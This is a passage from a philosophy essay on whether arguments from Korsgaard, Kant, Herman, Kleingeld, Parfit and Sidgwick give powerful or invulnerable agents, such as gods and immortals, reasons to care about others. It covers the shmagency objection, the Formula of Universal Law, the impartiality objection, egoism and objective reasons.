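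Critics have therefore focused on Gewirth's move from needing freedom to claiming a right to it. Williams objected that an agent can want others not to interfere, and resist them if they do, without thinking that they ought not to. Gewirth answered that if the boat builder denies that others ought to leave her alone, she accepts that they may interfere, and she cannot accept this while regarding her freedom as something she must have. However, a marathon runner may feel that she has to win without thinking that the other runners have a duty to let her. Similarly, the boat builder can be determined to keep her freedom without demanding that anyone respect it.

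### Agents and shmagents

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argued that to act is to make oneself into a unified agent, and that the principles of practical reason are the principles for doing this. As Garnett explains her view, anyone who is trying to act is already trying to follow these principles. Korsgaard's view is a form of constitutivism, like Smith's theory of ideal agents.

The philosopher David Enoch challenged all such theories in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose Korsgaard tells an opponent that he is not an agent unless he aims to unify himself. The opponent can answer that he is happy to be a shmagent, something very like an agent but without that aim. Enoch compares agency to chess. Someone who moves the pieces without trying for checkmate may not count as playing chess. But unless he has a reason to play chess, the fact that chess players try to win gives him no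 reason to try.

Constitutivists usually reply that people can give up chess but cannot give up agency. Garnett quotes Korsgaard's remark that "choosing not to act makes not acting a kind of action". The philosopher Luca Ferrero adds that only an agent can consider whether to be one, so someone who argues for becoming a shmagent is using the capacity he proposes to abandon. Enoch responds that being unable to leave a game is different from having a reason to win it. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day may see no point in winning.

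But the prisoner can judge chess by his other aims, while someone who questions agency as a whole has no other aims to judge it by. This gives Korsgaard a fair answer to people who deliberate as she describes. The difficulty is in how she defines an agent. If agency only means pursuing aims, almost nobody can escape it, but Caligula and the Mafioso are already agents without being committed to humanity. If agency requires that commitment, something might pursue its aims very effectively without ever having been an agent. Telling such a being that it can't opt out of agency would be no use, because it wouldn't be trying to opt out of anything.

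### From human beings to animals

Korsgaard bases morality on reflection, which in her view animals lack, but she already argued in *The Sources of Normativity* that we have obligations to them. Living things, she argued, act to preserve themselves, and pain is an animal's perception of a reason to change its condition. A hungry animal has a reason to eat, because it will otherwise die, and it perceives this reason without knowing that it has one. Its cries, like a person's words, are not mere noise, so it can obligate us in the same way that a person can.

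*Fellow Creatures* (2018) relies less on the animal's cries. Korsgaard argues that when people choose a meal or a warm bed, they treat what is good for them as good without qualification, as something worth pursuing that others should respect. But food and warmth are good for people because people are creatures whose lives can go well or badly, which has little to do with their ability to reason. So in valuing themselves, people value creatures that have a good of their own, and other animals have one too. Animals cannot help make moral laws, but the laws people make can still protect them.

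Korsgaard's argument would extend justice even to Hume's weak creatures. A sceptic can resist it at the same point as before, by saying only that his dinner is good for him. Korsgaard has to show that he also thinks of the dinner as good in a sense that concerns others.

### An agent that needs nobody

None of these arguments assumes that the agent is weak. If they work, they apply even to an agent that nobody can harm, provided that it reflects on its impulses or has purposes of its own. Hobbes believed that there could be no obligation without a lawgiver able to punish disobedience. Korsgaard agrees that obligation needs a lawgiver, but she thinks the agent is its own lawgiver and punishes itself through guilt and regret. On her view, an agent that nobody else could punish would still be accountable to itself.

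Some of the supporting examples do depend on vulnerability. If asked how it would like to be tormented, a god might answer that nobody could torment it. Nagel could reply that the god only has to think about its situation impersonally, and that other people can be as real as the god without being as strong. Gewirth's argument is harder to adapt to a god. The boat builder has some reason to demand that others respect her freedom, because they could take it away. A god would also need freedom to act, but if nobody could threaten that freedom, the god might never have reason to claim a right to it. It would then have claimed nothing that it had to grant to others.

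Ayars's theory also allows a god to be self-centred. It rules out the view that everyone should do what is best for themselves, since those decisions would clash. But Ayars grants that an egomaniac can coherently hold that everyone should do what is best for *him*, although the view is silly. Few people will agree to do this for a human egomaniac, but a sufficiently powerful egomaniac could force them to.

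But if the arguments succeed, a more powerful agent may have to do more. In *Action and Morality*, Pyka asks which of other people's reasons we must act on, given that we cannot act on all of them. Korsgaard says that we cannot have a duty to act on everyone's reasons because we are unable to, and that someone nearby who needs immediate help may have a special claim on us. An agent that could be everywhere and help everyone could not use inability as an excuse.

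The claim that reasons are public is hardest to establish for a being that never needs to reason with anyone. People naturally treat one another's reasons as relevant because they spend much of their lives making decisions together, but a self-sufficient being would have no need to do this. Korsgaard could reply that if the being understood its victims' language, it would still hear their pleas as pleas, whether or not it wanted anything from them. But a different kind of mind might understand every word without feeling the pressure people feel when someone calls their name. Wittgenstein's argument would not help the victims either, because the being could set rules for itself and sometimes break them.

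Walden (2018), in *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, mentions an argument from his earlier work that agency has social conditions, which commit agents to negotiating over what agency is. On that view, a being that had never dealt with anyone might be only a shmagent, not an agent. It could still be enormously powerful, and classifying it as a shmagent would do little to help the people at its mercy.

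## Can the strong accept a world in which no one helps anyone?

Korsgaard's argument about humanity starts from what an agent values, whereas Kant's own most famous test of right and wrong starts from what an agent could accept as a rule for everyone. This test, the Formula of Universal Law from his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), requires us to act only on maxims that we can also will to be universal laws. A maxim is the policy someone acts on, together with its aim, such as "I will cheat in exams to get better marks".

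The formula makes the familiar question "What if everyone did that?" more precise. Most people have reason to worry about the answer, because they would suffer if everyone stole or lied. An agent that nobody could rob and that needed no help might not mind such a world.

### The prosperous man

A maxim can fail Kant's test in two ways. Some maxims could not exist as universal laws. Kant imagines a man who needs money and considers borrowing it by promising to repay it, though he knows he cannot. If everyone in need did this, lenders would laugh at such promises and nobody could get money by making them. Other maxims could be universal laws, but nobody could will this without contradiction. Kant links the first kind of failure to strict duties and the second to wider ones, which leave people some choice about how to fulfil them.

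His example of the second kind is a prosperous man who sees others struggling. The man takes nothing from them and does not envy them, but he has no wish to help them. Kant grants that the human race could survive if everyone thought this way, and might even do better than it does now, when people praise sympathy and then cheat one another. But he argues that the man cannot will such a world, because he may need other people's love and sympathy, and under his own law he would have no hope of getting them.

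Sidgwick found two weaknesses in this argument. Some people value their independence so much that they would endure any hardship rather than accept help. And even if everyone in distress wants help, a strong man can weigh his chances in advance. He may easily conclude that he and people like him would gain from general egoism, because benevolence would bring them more trouble than profit.

Suppose that in a world where people help one another, the strong man expects to help others fifty times and to lose 1 unit of value each time. He thinks there is one chance in twenty that he will need help himself, and that this help would be worth 500 units to him. He therefore expects to lose 50 units from the practice of helping and gain 25, so he would prefer a world without it. A weaker man with one chance in five of needing the same help would expect to gain 100, so he would prefer to keep the practice.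 If Kant's argument rests on this kind of calculation, it implies that the weaker man has a duty to help others and the stronger man does not.

### Herman on needing help

The American philosopher Barbara Herman denies that the argument rests on such a calculation. *Herman on Mutual Aid (II)* (2012) explains her view that no rational being can give up certain ends, which she identifies with what Kant called "true needs". They include whatever people need to go on acting as rational agents. People can pursue their ends by using their own powers, using things, or relying on the services of others. Because human powers are limited, nobody can be sure of meeting these needs alone. The strong man therefore cannot disregard his one chance in twenty, however much trouble doing so would save him.

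He might try to escape by giving up every end that requires help. Herman replies that he would then have to rank independence above everything else he cares about, whatever happened to him. He might even need help to resist the temptation to abandon this policy. *Herman on Mutual Aid (II)* does not find this conclusive, and adds that helping can put a person's true needs at risk. A rich woman who gives away her money may later be unable to afford expensive medical treatment. Herman answers that the argument concerns what agency requires in general and need not protect people against every misfortune. That seems enough to rule out a policy of complete indifference, but it does not settle how much the rich woman should give.

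On Herman's view, even a small chance of needing help matters, so immortality may strengthen Kant's argument. Suppose an agent has a one in 10,000 chance each year of needing a rescue that only others could provide. Over fifty years, the risk is about 0.5%. Over 100,000 years, it is more than 99.99%, as long as the yearly chance does not fall. An agent that never aged but could be trapped under a mountain would have a strong interest in living among helpful people.

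An agent that nothing could trap or injure would have no such interest. Herman accepts that rational beings who did not depend on others would have no duty to help. In her view, Kant's law applies to every rational being but need not give them all the same duties. On this argument, an agent that could save a drowning child with no effort or risk might have no duty to do so, while a weak swimmer on the same shore would have a duty to help drowning people when he could.

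### Doing it to others

Parfit shows that the strong can pass Kant's test without being invulnerable. He thinks the test works best for acts that many people could do, whose effects are similar, and whose burdens fall more or less at random. Ordinary theft is one example, since each thief gains from his own thefts but would lose more if everyone stole. The test even works for overfishing, where each boat does almost no harm but all the boats together empty the sea of fish.

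Kant's formula works badly when only certain people bear the burden. A wrongdoer who applies the Golden Rule asks how he would like others to do the same thing to him. If he applies Kant's formula, he asks whether he could will that everyone does it to others, and he may know that even then nobody would do it to him. Parfit calls this the impartiality objection.

His first example is a white hotel owner in the age of segregation who turns Black guests away. Every other hotel in the area already does the same, and the owner is happy for this to continue. He would also be happy for everyone, including the people he excludes, to believe that it was right. Many men who treated women as inferior could have willed that all men did so and that everyone approved, since this was nearly true for most of history. Rich people who give nothing to the poor can will that no rich person ever gives anything.

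We could try describing these acts more generally. A man who wills that everyone treats the *opposite* sex as inferior wills that women treat men as inferior too. But Parfit points out that men have had more power, so this might not trouble them much. The rich could happily will that everyone gives nothing to people in the opposite financial position, because the poor have nothing to give. And the weak would fail if they tried to exploit the strong.

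A defender of Kant also cannot reply that the hotel owner's choice is irrational because it is wrong, or because reason requires him to care about his guests. Kant's formula is supposed to tell us which acts are wrong, so relying on these claims when applying it would be circular.

Herman's argument would not stop the hotel owner either. He may need a doctor or a loan one day, but he can get both from other white people. He could therefore will a world in which everyone helps only members of their own group. He has a reason to want the people he depends on to be helpful, but this reason need not extend to anyone he can safely do without.

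### Looking for the contradiction

Kant said that a person who tried to will an immoral maxim as a universal law would contradict himself, and his defenders have tried to explain how. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, argues that the contradiction is practical, meaning that the agent's purpose would fail in a world where everyone used the same method to achieve it. To will an end is to see oneself as bringing it about, which includes using the necessary means. The false promiser intends to get money by promising to repay it, but he also wills a world in which such promises get nobody any money.

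The prosperous man's maxim does not defeat any purpose of its own, so Korsgaard suggests that some purposes belong to every will, such as being effective in pursuing its ends and being free to adopt new ones. People could not achieve these purposes as well without one another's help. But a being that could do everything alone would be just as effective in a world where nobody helped anyone.

Violence is a harder case, because killing someone works no matter how many other people do it. Korsgaard considers a man who murders a rival to get a job. She argues that wanting the job includes wanting to keep it, and that he could not feel secure in it if murder were the normal way of getting jobs. She admits that this does not cover killing out of hatred or revenge, since the killer need not want to keep anything afterwards. An invulnerable agent could also kill for gain without contradiction, since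 it would not have to fear being murdered for what it gained.

Her account of false promises does apply to such an agent. Suppose a god tells some villagers that it will send rain if they build it a temple, but does not intend to send any. If everyone knew that promises like this were false, the villagers would not build the temple. The god cannot avoid this problem by restricting its maxim to gods, because Kant assumes that people would know about the universal law, so the villagers would know that gods make false promises. The contradiction arises even if the villagers could never deceive or harm the god, because the god's plan depends on their trust. But a god that could force them to build the temple would not need their trust, and this argument would not show that using force is wrong.

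Pauline Kleingeld locates the contradiction elsewhere. In *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (2017), she observes that Kant asks whether we can act on a maxim and *simultaneously* will it as a law for everyone. I would contradict myself if I willed that I eat chocolate and also that nobody does. As she reads the example, the prosperous man refuses to help others but wants their help when he needs it. He cannot consistently want this help and also will a world in which nobody gets any. However, Kleingeld concedes that the argument does not apply to someone who refuses both to give help and to accept it.

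In *The Volition Self-Contradiction Interpretation of Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Walschots (2023) argues that Kleingeld, like Korsgaard, has to assume that every human will has happiness as a purpose. In *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, Kleingeld (2023) replies that she needs only a claim about means. Finite rational beings, so far as they are rational, will the means to their ends, including ends they may adopt later. They cannot be certain what these later ends will be, or whether they will need help to achieve them. Someone who refuses all help is therefore irrational, because he adopts ends while rejecting means that those ends may require.

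This is a good answer to Sidgwick's proud, independent man, who cannot know what he will want in thirty years. But an agent with full foreknowledge could know all its future ends, and might know that it could achieve them alone. Kleingeld herself contrasts finite beings with God, who in Kant's view makes something real immediately by willing it. Such a being would never need help to achieve its ends.

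Kleingeld also answers the killer who acts out of hatred. If this killer willed his maxim as a universal law, he would be willing that others kill him when they hated him, which would end all his projects. But an invulnerable killer could will this law, knowing that anyone who tried to kill it would fail.

Perhaps the test should require us to imagine that everyone who acts on the principle succeeds. In her earlier paper, Kleingeld says that someone who gives his own interests unlimited priority must will a world in which others actually subordinate his interests to theirs, not merely try to. If this applied to a tyrant, he could not pass the test just by being stronger than everyone else. But a test that always required everyone to succeed would condemn too much. Parfit, criticising another Kantian's version of the formula, points out that we cannot all win Olympic gold medals or become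 doctors, and that there is nothing wrong with trying. Kleingeld can explain why competitive sport is permissible, since the players consent and the rules limit what they may do to one another. It is less clear what she should say about a student who takes the last place at a medical school from someone who never agreed to compete.

### Putting the strong in someone else's place

Three American philosophers have read Kant's formula in ways that would avoid the impartiality objection. On Thomas Nagel's reading, the hotel owner has to imagine that he will be in everyone else's position, including that of the guests he turns away. According to John Rawls, the owner should ask what he could will if he knew nothing about himself, not even his race. T. M. Scanlon thinks the owner should ask whether *everyone*, including the guests, could will his maxim as a universal law.

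Parfit argues that Kant meant none of these things. Kant says that the prosperous man would rob *himself* of the help he wishes for. If the man were supposed to imagine being each of the people who needed help, it would be strange for Kant not to mention it here. Kant also never suggests imagining that we know nothing about ourselves. And he states the formula nearly twenty times without referring to what everyone could will.

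Nagel and Rawls defend their readings partly by saying that Kant's formula would otherwise face serious objections. Parfit replies that even the greatest philosophers can overlook objections. Scanlon argues, more convincingly, that Kant thought his formulas had the same implications, which they would not if this one concerned only what the agent could will. Parfit's explanation is that Kant assumed everyone could rationally will whatever any one person could. The case of the hotel owner and his guests shows that this assumption is doubtful when people have unequal power.

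Parfit therefore treats the three proposals as ways of improving the formula, and he develops Scanlon's into a contractualist principle of his own. Any of them would make it much harder for an invulnerable agent to pass the test, because its strength would no longer decide the result. But the agent could ask why it should choose as if it were mortal when it knows that it is not, or why it matters what mortals could will. Kant's original test was at least meant to condemn wrongdoers on the basis of what they themselves could will.

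### Treating people as ends

Another of Kant's principles, the Formula of Humanity, requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. He applies it to someone who harms nobody but helps nobody either. He says that leaving people alone agrees with their humanity only negatively, and that to agree with it positively, we must also try, as far as we can, to advance their ends. He does not mention here that this person may need help one day.

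This requires more than the Formula of Universal Law does. Formosa and Sticker, in *Kant and the Demandingness of the Virtue of Beneficence*, describe a man who never violates anyone's rights but plans to help others exactly once in his life. He passes the universal law test because anyone in trouble in a world of such people would still have some hope of rescue. He would fall short under the Formula of Humanity, which requires him to make other people's ends his own. Under that formula, the hotel owner and the invulnerable killer also act wrongly, because their victims are ends in themselves even if nobody could ever treat the wrongdoers the same way.

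Sidgwick doubted that Kant could get a duty to help from this principle. An end is usually something we try to bring about, whereas humanity already exists. More seriously, Kant says that human beings are ends because they are rational, but the aims that benevolence requires us to promote depend largely on desires, which Kant does not regard as rational. It is therefore unclear why respecting a hungry traveller as a rational being would require me to care whether he gets the dinner he wants.

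A Kantian can answer that the traveller has decided that dinner is worth having, rather than merely feeling an urge to eat. He is also working out how to get it, so by helping him I support his use of reason. This explains how helping can be a form of respect, but it assumes that I have reason to value his rational nature as well as my own. Korsgaard's argument about humanity was meant to show that I do. If it fails, an agent that values only itself can admit that the traveller is rational and still let him go hungry.

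### A will that needs no "ought"

Kant thought that the moral law applied to beings far more perfect than us, but not as a command. Human beings need to be told what they ought to do because they do not always want to do what reason shows to be good. Kant called a will "holy" if it could never adopt a maxim that conflicted with the moral law, and his chief example was God. There would be no point in telling God that he ought to be just, since he already wills what the law requires. The law still holds for God, much as the rules of addition hold for someone who never gets a sum wrong.

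Kant included every rational being because moral requirements are supposed to bind absolutely. If they depended on special features of human nature, they would bind only beings with those features, and might have been different if people had been made differently. He therefore tried to derive the moral law from the idea of a rational being as such. Facts about human beings could then help to show what the law requires of them, but could not explain why it binds them.

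Becoming invulnerable does not give an agent a holy will. The gods of Greek myth had little to fear from mortals but were often jealous and vengeful, so on Kant's view they would still be subject to an "ought". Kant said in the *Groundwork* that duty does not apply to the sovereign of the realm of ends, his ideal community of rational beings under common laws. This sovereign would have no needs and unlimited power. But a being with these advantages and a taste for cruelty would not be exempt from duty, because it would still be tempted to act against the law, and that temptation is what makes the law a command.

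It is harder to say what the law would require of such a being. It could not will that everyone make false promises while using one itself to win people's trust. But the arguments from possible need and from security give it no reason to help anyone or to refrain from violence, and it could accept a world in which no one helped anyone. To show that it must care about people it has no use for, a Kantian has to rely on the Formula of Humanity, and therefore on the claim that any rational being has reason to value the humanity of others.

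## Do the interests of others give every agent reasons, whatever it wants?

Kantians try to derive concern for others from something the agent already wills or values. Objectivists think this is unnecessary. In their view, a stranger's pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, whether or not they want to help or would want to after thinking clearly. But most objectivists also hold that people have special reasons to pursue their own good, so they have to explain what happens when these reasons conflict with the reasons to help others. Sidgwick thought reason alone could not settle such conflicts.

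### Sidgwick's two principles

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) says it seems to him as certain as any axiom of arithmetic that he should treat others as he thinks he ought to be treated in similar conditions, and do what he believes will best promote everyone's happiness. He called this rational benevolence. But he also thought that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that each of us is concerned with the quality of our own life in a way we are not with anyone else's. He could not see how to prove that this distinction should not affect a person's ultimate aim, so prudence seemed to him as reasonable as benevolence.

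Sidgwick argued that an egoist who says his own happiness is part of what is good for the universe as a whole has to admit that other people's happiness is part of it too. But the egoist can avoid this argument by saying only that his happiness is the rational aim for him.

Sidgwick thought that these principles usually recommend the same conduct. He considered selfishness extremely imprudent, because people who think constantly about their own happiness soon stop enjoying things. Yet duty may require someone to risk his life for people he hardly knows. Sympathy won't always make up for the sacrifice, since nearly everyone feels much more for family and close friends than for humanity in general. Without a God who rewarded such sacrifices, practical reason would be "divided against itself" and would stop motivating us in either direction, leaving non-rational impulses to decide what we did.

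The implications for the gap depend on how we interpret the two principles. A doctor might have a duty to enter a plague town where she would probably die. According to *The Dualism of the Practical Reason* (2008), Sidgwick thinks that when the principles conflict, we have no stronger reason to follow one than the other. In that case the doctor could rationally stay away, even though doing so would be wrong. Skelton, in *Sidgwick's Ethics*, describes the principles as coordinate but conflicting requirements of rationality. If both are strict requirements, the doctor will act against reason whatever she does.

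*The Dualism of the Practical Reason* adds that two conflicting principles cannot both be self-evident. One solution is to weaken them, so that a person's own good and the good of others both provide reasons, but neither always provides the strongest reason. Parfit eventually took this view, but he first attacked egoism directly.

### Pressing egoism from both sides

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses the Self-interest Theory, which gives each person the aim of making her own life go as well as possible. According to this theory, a person should give equal weight to every part of her future, but she need not give other people's interests the same weight as her own. She may discount a distant event because it is less likely to happen, but not merely because it is distant.

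Suppose a painful injection today would spare a woman a week of severe pain forty years from now. The Self-interest Theory implies that she should have the injection, even if she now cares nothing about her old age. If the injection would instead help researchers spare a stranger a week of equally severe pain, the theory implies that she has no reason to have it unless helping would benefit her.

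A moralist can ask the woman why pain should matter less because someone else will feel it. Suppose she answers that only her own pain gives her reasons. On what Parfit calls the Present-aim Theory, her reasons now depend on what she wants now, so a defender of this theory can ask why a pain forty years away should matter to her today, when she does not care about it. She could reply that pain hurts just as much whenever it comes, but the moralist can point out that this is also true whoever feels it. If she says instead that reasons belong to a particular person, the Present-aim theorist can say that they belong to a person at a particular time.

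An egoist would naturally answer that the boundary between people is deeper than the boundary between times. The woman who has the injection will enjoy the benefit herself, whereas the stranger's relief does nothing to compensate her. Sidgwick thought this distinction fundamental, but Parfit spent much of the book arguing that it is less deep than we suppose. In one of his thought experiments, surgeons divide my brain and put each half into a different body. Two people wake up with my character and memories. They cannot both be me, since they are two people, and neither has a better claim to be me than the other. But if only one half had survived, I would have survived too, and Parfit thought that a double success could hardly be as bad for me as death. He concluded that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, not identity itself.

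Psychological connections can be strong or weak. The woman may be only weakly connected to herself at seventy, and an immortal might have no connection to itself in 10,000 years. If these connections are what justify special concern for one's own future, the immortal may have no more prudential reason to protect that distant self than to protect a stranger. An egoist who still thinks the immortal should protect its distant self has to explain why it may ignore the stranger.

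These arguments do not show that the immortal must care about the stranger. It could respond by caring about neither of them, and the simplest version of the Present-aim Theory would support that response. Parfit thought that, on a better version, some desires might be irrational and others rationally required. To show that indifference to other people is a mistake, he needed reasons that do not depend on what an agent wants.

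### Agony next Tuesday

In *On What Matters*, published in 2011, Parfit argued that all reasons are of this kind. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, sets out what he takes to be Parfit's favourite argument against desire-based theories, the agony argument:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
2. Desire-based theories cannot guarantee this, because someone might have no present desire to avoid it, even after informed deliberation.
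3. So desire-based theories are false.

Parfit thought that agony is bad because the person in agony intensely dislikes what she feels, not because the sensation is bad in itself. He distinguished disliking from wanting, because we can dislike only what we are feeling now but can want to avoid something that has not happened yet. So a person who will hate tomorrow's pain may have no desire today that avoiding it would fulfil.

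*Reasons and Persons* describes a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He does not believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays, or that someone else will feel it, and when Tuesday comes he will mind the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought him irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony. But on a desire-based theory, he seems to have decisive reason to choose the agony.

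Sharon Street, who accepted that a coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people, also defended the man with Future Tuesday Indifference. She argued that once we describe him fully, he seems very unlike us but not irrational. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), which disagrees with her, explains one of her interpretations. If the man's preferences change at midnight, he is effectively at war with himself. Earlier in the week he plots to ensure that he will suffer on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he regrets having arranged an agonising operation. If instead his preferences never change, and he does not mind Tuesday's pain even while he feels it, then he is not in agony on Parfit's own account of agony.

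The second version is harmless only because it removes the suffering. The first explains how the man could be consistent at any given moment, but Tuesday is still just as terrible. Parfit could say that on Monday the man treats his future self much as Caligula treats his victims, but that comparison will not convince anyone who agrees with Street about Caligula. The example is most useful against people who accept desire-based theories because prudence seems obviously rational to them. They have to choose between the theory and the rationality of prudence.

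Sobel accepts that we all have reasons to avoid future agony but denies that this refutes desire-based theories. He argues that disliking a sensation may itself be a kind of desire, and a particularly good one for such a theory to rely on, because someone feeling a sensation knows exactly what it is like. He also complains that Parfit defines desire-based theories too narrowly. A broader theory could allow the man's dislike on Tuesday to give him a reason on Monday.

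This is a reasonable defence of prudence, but if the man has a reason on Monday because of an attitude he will have on Tuesday, then reasons can come from attitudes that an agent does not yet have. A stranger in agony also has an attitude that the agent lacks, and it might give the agent a reason too. Defenders of the broader theory can insist that only the agent's own attitudes count, whenever he has them. They must then explain, as the egoist had to, why it matters who has an attitude but not when.

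Parfit also has to show that your agony gives me reasons. An objectivist could hold that my agony gives me reasons whatever I want, but that yours gives reasons only to you. Parfit answers that my agony is worth preventing because of what it is like to be in a state that one hates, and your agony is like that too. This is a judgement about what matters, not a proof. Sobel observes that more people agree that they have reasons to avoid their own future agony than agree that they have reasons to be moral.

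### Your leg or a stranger's life

Parfit thought that we have reasons to care as much about other people's well-being as about our own, but he did not conclude that we must always be impartial. We cannot pursue everything worth achieving, so we can often rationally choose among several aims. Hooker (2021), in *Parfit's Final Arguments in Normative Ethics*, lists the kinds of reason Parfit had in mind: self-interested reasons, impartial reasons, reasons to benefit people close to us, such as friends and family, and reasons to do whatever morality requires.

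In Parfit's case Earthquake, you and a stranger, Black, are trapped in collapsing wreckage, and rescuers can save either your leg or Black's life. Parfit believed that you could rationally choose either. He used the case to test the principle that it is wrong to treat people in ways to which they could not rationally consent. If your own good were your only source of reasons, you could not rationally consent to losing your leg. Black could not rationally consent to dying either, so the rescuers would act wrongly whatever they did. But if Black's life also gives you reasons, you and Black could both rationally consent to her rescue. An egoist can reject the principle about consent, but would then need another explanation of why the rescuers may save Black.

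Black has less freedom to choose than you do. Parfit thought that if she is young and can expect a good life, she could not rationally agree to die so that you could keep your leg. On his view, then, rationality limits self-sacrifice as well as selfishness.

Your reasons to save your leg and your reasons to save Black in Earthquake need not be exactly balanced. If they were, a small extra benefit would tip the balance. But if saving your leg would also save your watch, it is hard to believe that you would have to let Black die. Parfit, in *Responses*, explains that when two very different things are only imprecisely equal, one of them can improve and they may still be imprecisely equal. Keeping your leg is not worse than saving Black, and saving Black is not worse than keeping your leg and your watch, but keeping your leg alone is clearly worse than keeping both.

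Parfit (2016), in *Conflicting Reasons*, uses this idea to answer Sidgwick, whom he reads as holding that there are no truths about the relative strength of impartial and self-interested reasons. Parfit thinks there are such truths but that they are imprecise. In his view, impartial moral reasons decisively outweigh many self-interested ones, but we often have sufficient self-interested reasons to do what makes things go worse, and sometimes to act wrongly.

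Suppose a sinking ship has too few life-jackets. Parfit suggests that it may not be wrong to take the last one before someone else can reach it. Pulling it off a passenger who is already wearing it would be wrong, but a man who would otherwise drown might have sufficient reason to do it. He also has a strong reason not to, since the passenger's life matters as much as his own. On this view, there is always some reason for moral concern, even when someone has sufficient reason to act wrongly. Someone who let a stranger die to avoid being late for breakfast would not have sufficient reason.

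Smith, in *Desires, values, reasons, and the dualism of practical reason*, thinks that Parfit's theory strongly supports something like Sidgwick's dualism. If reasons come from what is valuable, and some things are good for me while others are good impartially, it is not obvious what could determine how much of one is worth how much of the other. Parfit can reply that we make such comparisons confidently in extreme cases, such as breakfast against a life. That makes his view less troubling than Sidgwick's, because it leaves conflicts unresolved only when neither stake is much greater than the other. But he has no formula for where that range begins or ends.

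### When helping costs almost nothing

Parfit's view has very different implications for the powerful than the self-interested answer does. Suppose, for illustration, that people can rationally give their own good more weight than a stranger's, up to a vague limit somewhere between ten and a hundred times as much. Rescuing a drowning child is worth 1,000 units to the child. A weak swimmer who would lose 50 units by attempting the rescue could justify staying on the shore only by giving his own good at least twenty times as much weight as the child's. That is within the vague range, so he may have sufficient reason not to go. A strong swimmer who would lose only 1 unit would need to give his own good at least 1,000 times as much weight, which is above the limit, so he could not rationally refuse to help.

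If an agent were invulnerable and could save a child without losing anything, it would have no self-interested reason not to. On Herman's reading of Kant, it might have no duty to help, because it would never need help itself. An objective theory implies that it would still have a reason to help, because that reason comes from the child's need. The agent would also lack the best excuse for wrongdoing, since it would never have to choose between drowning and taking someone else's life-jacket.

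Not every kind of power makes helping others a small sacrifice. If each rescue took 1 unit from an agent, a million rescues would take a million units, and at some point a strong but finite agent might reasonably stop. An immortal but vulnerable agent could also have more to lose than any human. If saving someone with fifty years left would deprive it of a thousand happy years, it would have a much stronger self-interested reason to refuse than a mortal could have.

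Power can also give an agent reasons to act wrongly for other people's sake. Act consequentialism is the view that we ought always to do what would make things go best. Parfit thinks that people who reject it may have to accept that impartial reasons are sometimes strong enough to permit wrongdoing, or even to require it. Suppose that killing one innocent child would end a war and save a million people. If the killing would be wrong but the reasons for it were decisive, reason would require a wrong act. Very few people have such a choice, but an agent that could change the course of wars might have it often. Real concern for others would then lead it to kill the child.

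### Parfit and Korsgaard on the authority of reasons

All of this depends on there being reasons that hold whatever an agent wants. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard objects that realists, who believe in such reasons, assert that the reasons have authority without explaining why. Suppose a woman's captors will kill her unless she betrays her friends. She asks why she has to die for them, and a realist replies that it is simply true that she must not betray them. Korsgaard thinks this doesn't answer her question, because she wants to know why that truth should govern what she does, and the answer could only come from something in her own will.

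Korsgaard also argues that a norm can guide someone only if that person is already committed to it as an agent. Knowing about the norm is not enough. If the woman needed a second norm requiring her to apply the first, she would need a third requiring her to apply the second, and so on.

Parfit thought that if the woman knows she has decisive reason not to betray her friends, she cannot sensibly ask whether she has a reason not to do it. She can ask whether this knowledge will move her, but that is a question about her psychology. He believed Korsgaard had answered the psychological question instead of the one about reasons. Korsgaard explains obligation by what people cannot reject on reflection, or what they could not live with having done. A man who washes his hands compulsively may also find it unbearable to stop, but that does not show he has a reason to go on.

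Parfit (2006), in *Normativity*, makes a similar complaint about the British philosopher R. M. Hare. A young Swiss guest of Hare's had read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare persuaded him that to say something matters is to express concern about it, and that since he was concerned about several things, he could hardly mean that nothing mattered. Parfit thinks Hare misunderstood the guest's fear, which was that nothing is worth caring about. That could be true even if everyone cares about something. Hare did not remind his guest that some things, such as suffering, do matter, because on Hare's view nothing can truly be described as mattering.

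Korsgaard has a better defence than Hare, because she thinks an impulse, however irresistible, creates an obligation only if the agent endorses it on reflection. The man who washes his hands can step back from his compulsion and reject it. The woman steps back from her fear and endorses her loyalty, and in doing so she already treats it as a reason. But the Mafioso also endorses his code on reflection, so Korsgaard still needs her disputed argument that he must value his victims' humanity.

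Parfit can say that the Mafioso is mistaken without showing that the Mafioso has betrayed any commitment. He can say the same of a god that tortures mortals and has no desire to stop. But he may have nothing to say that would change the god's mind. Even knowing every empirical fact might not correct the god's mistake, since Parfit holds that no empirical evidence could reveal the basic truths about reasons.

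Some philosophers find such truths mysterious. In his late work *Responses*, Parfit tries to make them less so by comparing them to the truths of logic and mathematics, which are not facts about the natural world. He argues that arithmetic can be true even if numbers do not exist, and that it can likewise be true that suffering gives us reasons even if reasons are not among the things that exist in the universe. He calls this view non-realist cognitivism. He still believes that without such truths nothing would matter, because we would have no reason to care about anything.

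The comparison eases the worry that reasons would have to be strange invisible objects. It also explains how the god could be wrong without contradicting itself, just as someone who miscounts a pile of coins is wrong whatever total he wants. But people who disagree about a sum can usually find the error by checking each other's working. Parfit and Street knew the same facts about the man who was indifferent to Tuesdays, and neither could point to a mistaken step in the other's reasoning.

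## Why should the powerful keep to principles that everyone could accept?

Contractualists hope to settle moral questions by asking which principles everyone could accept. On Gauthier's view, the answer depends partly on each person's bargaining power, so the strong can hold out for better terms. Kantian contractualists, by contrast, try to stop bargaining power from affecting the answer.

### Taking threats out of the agreement

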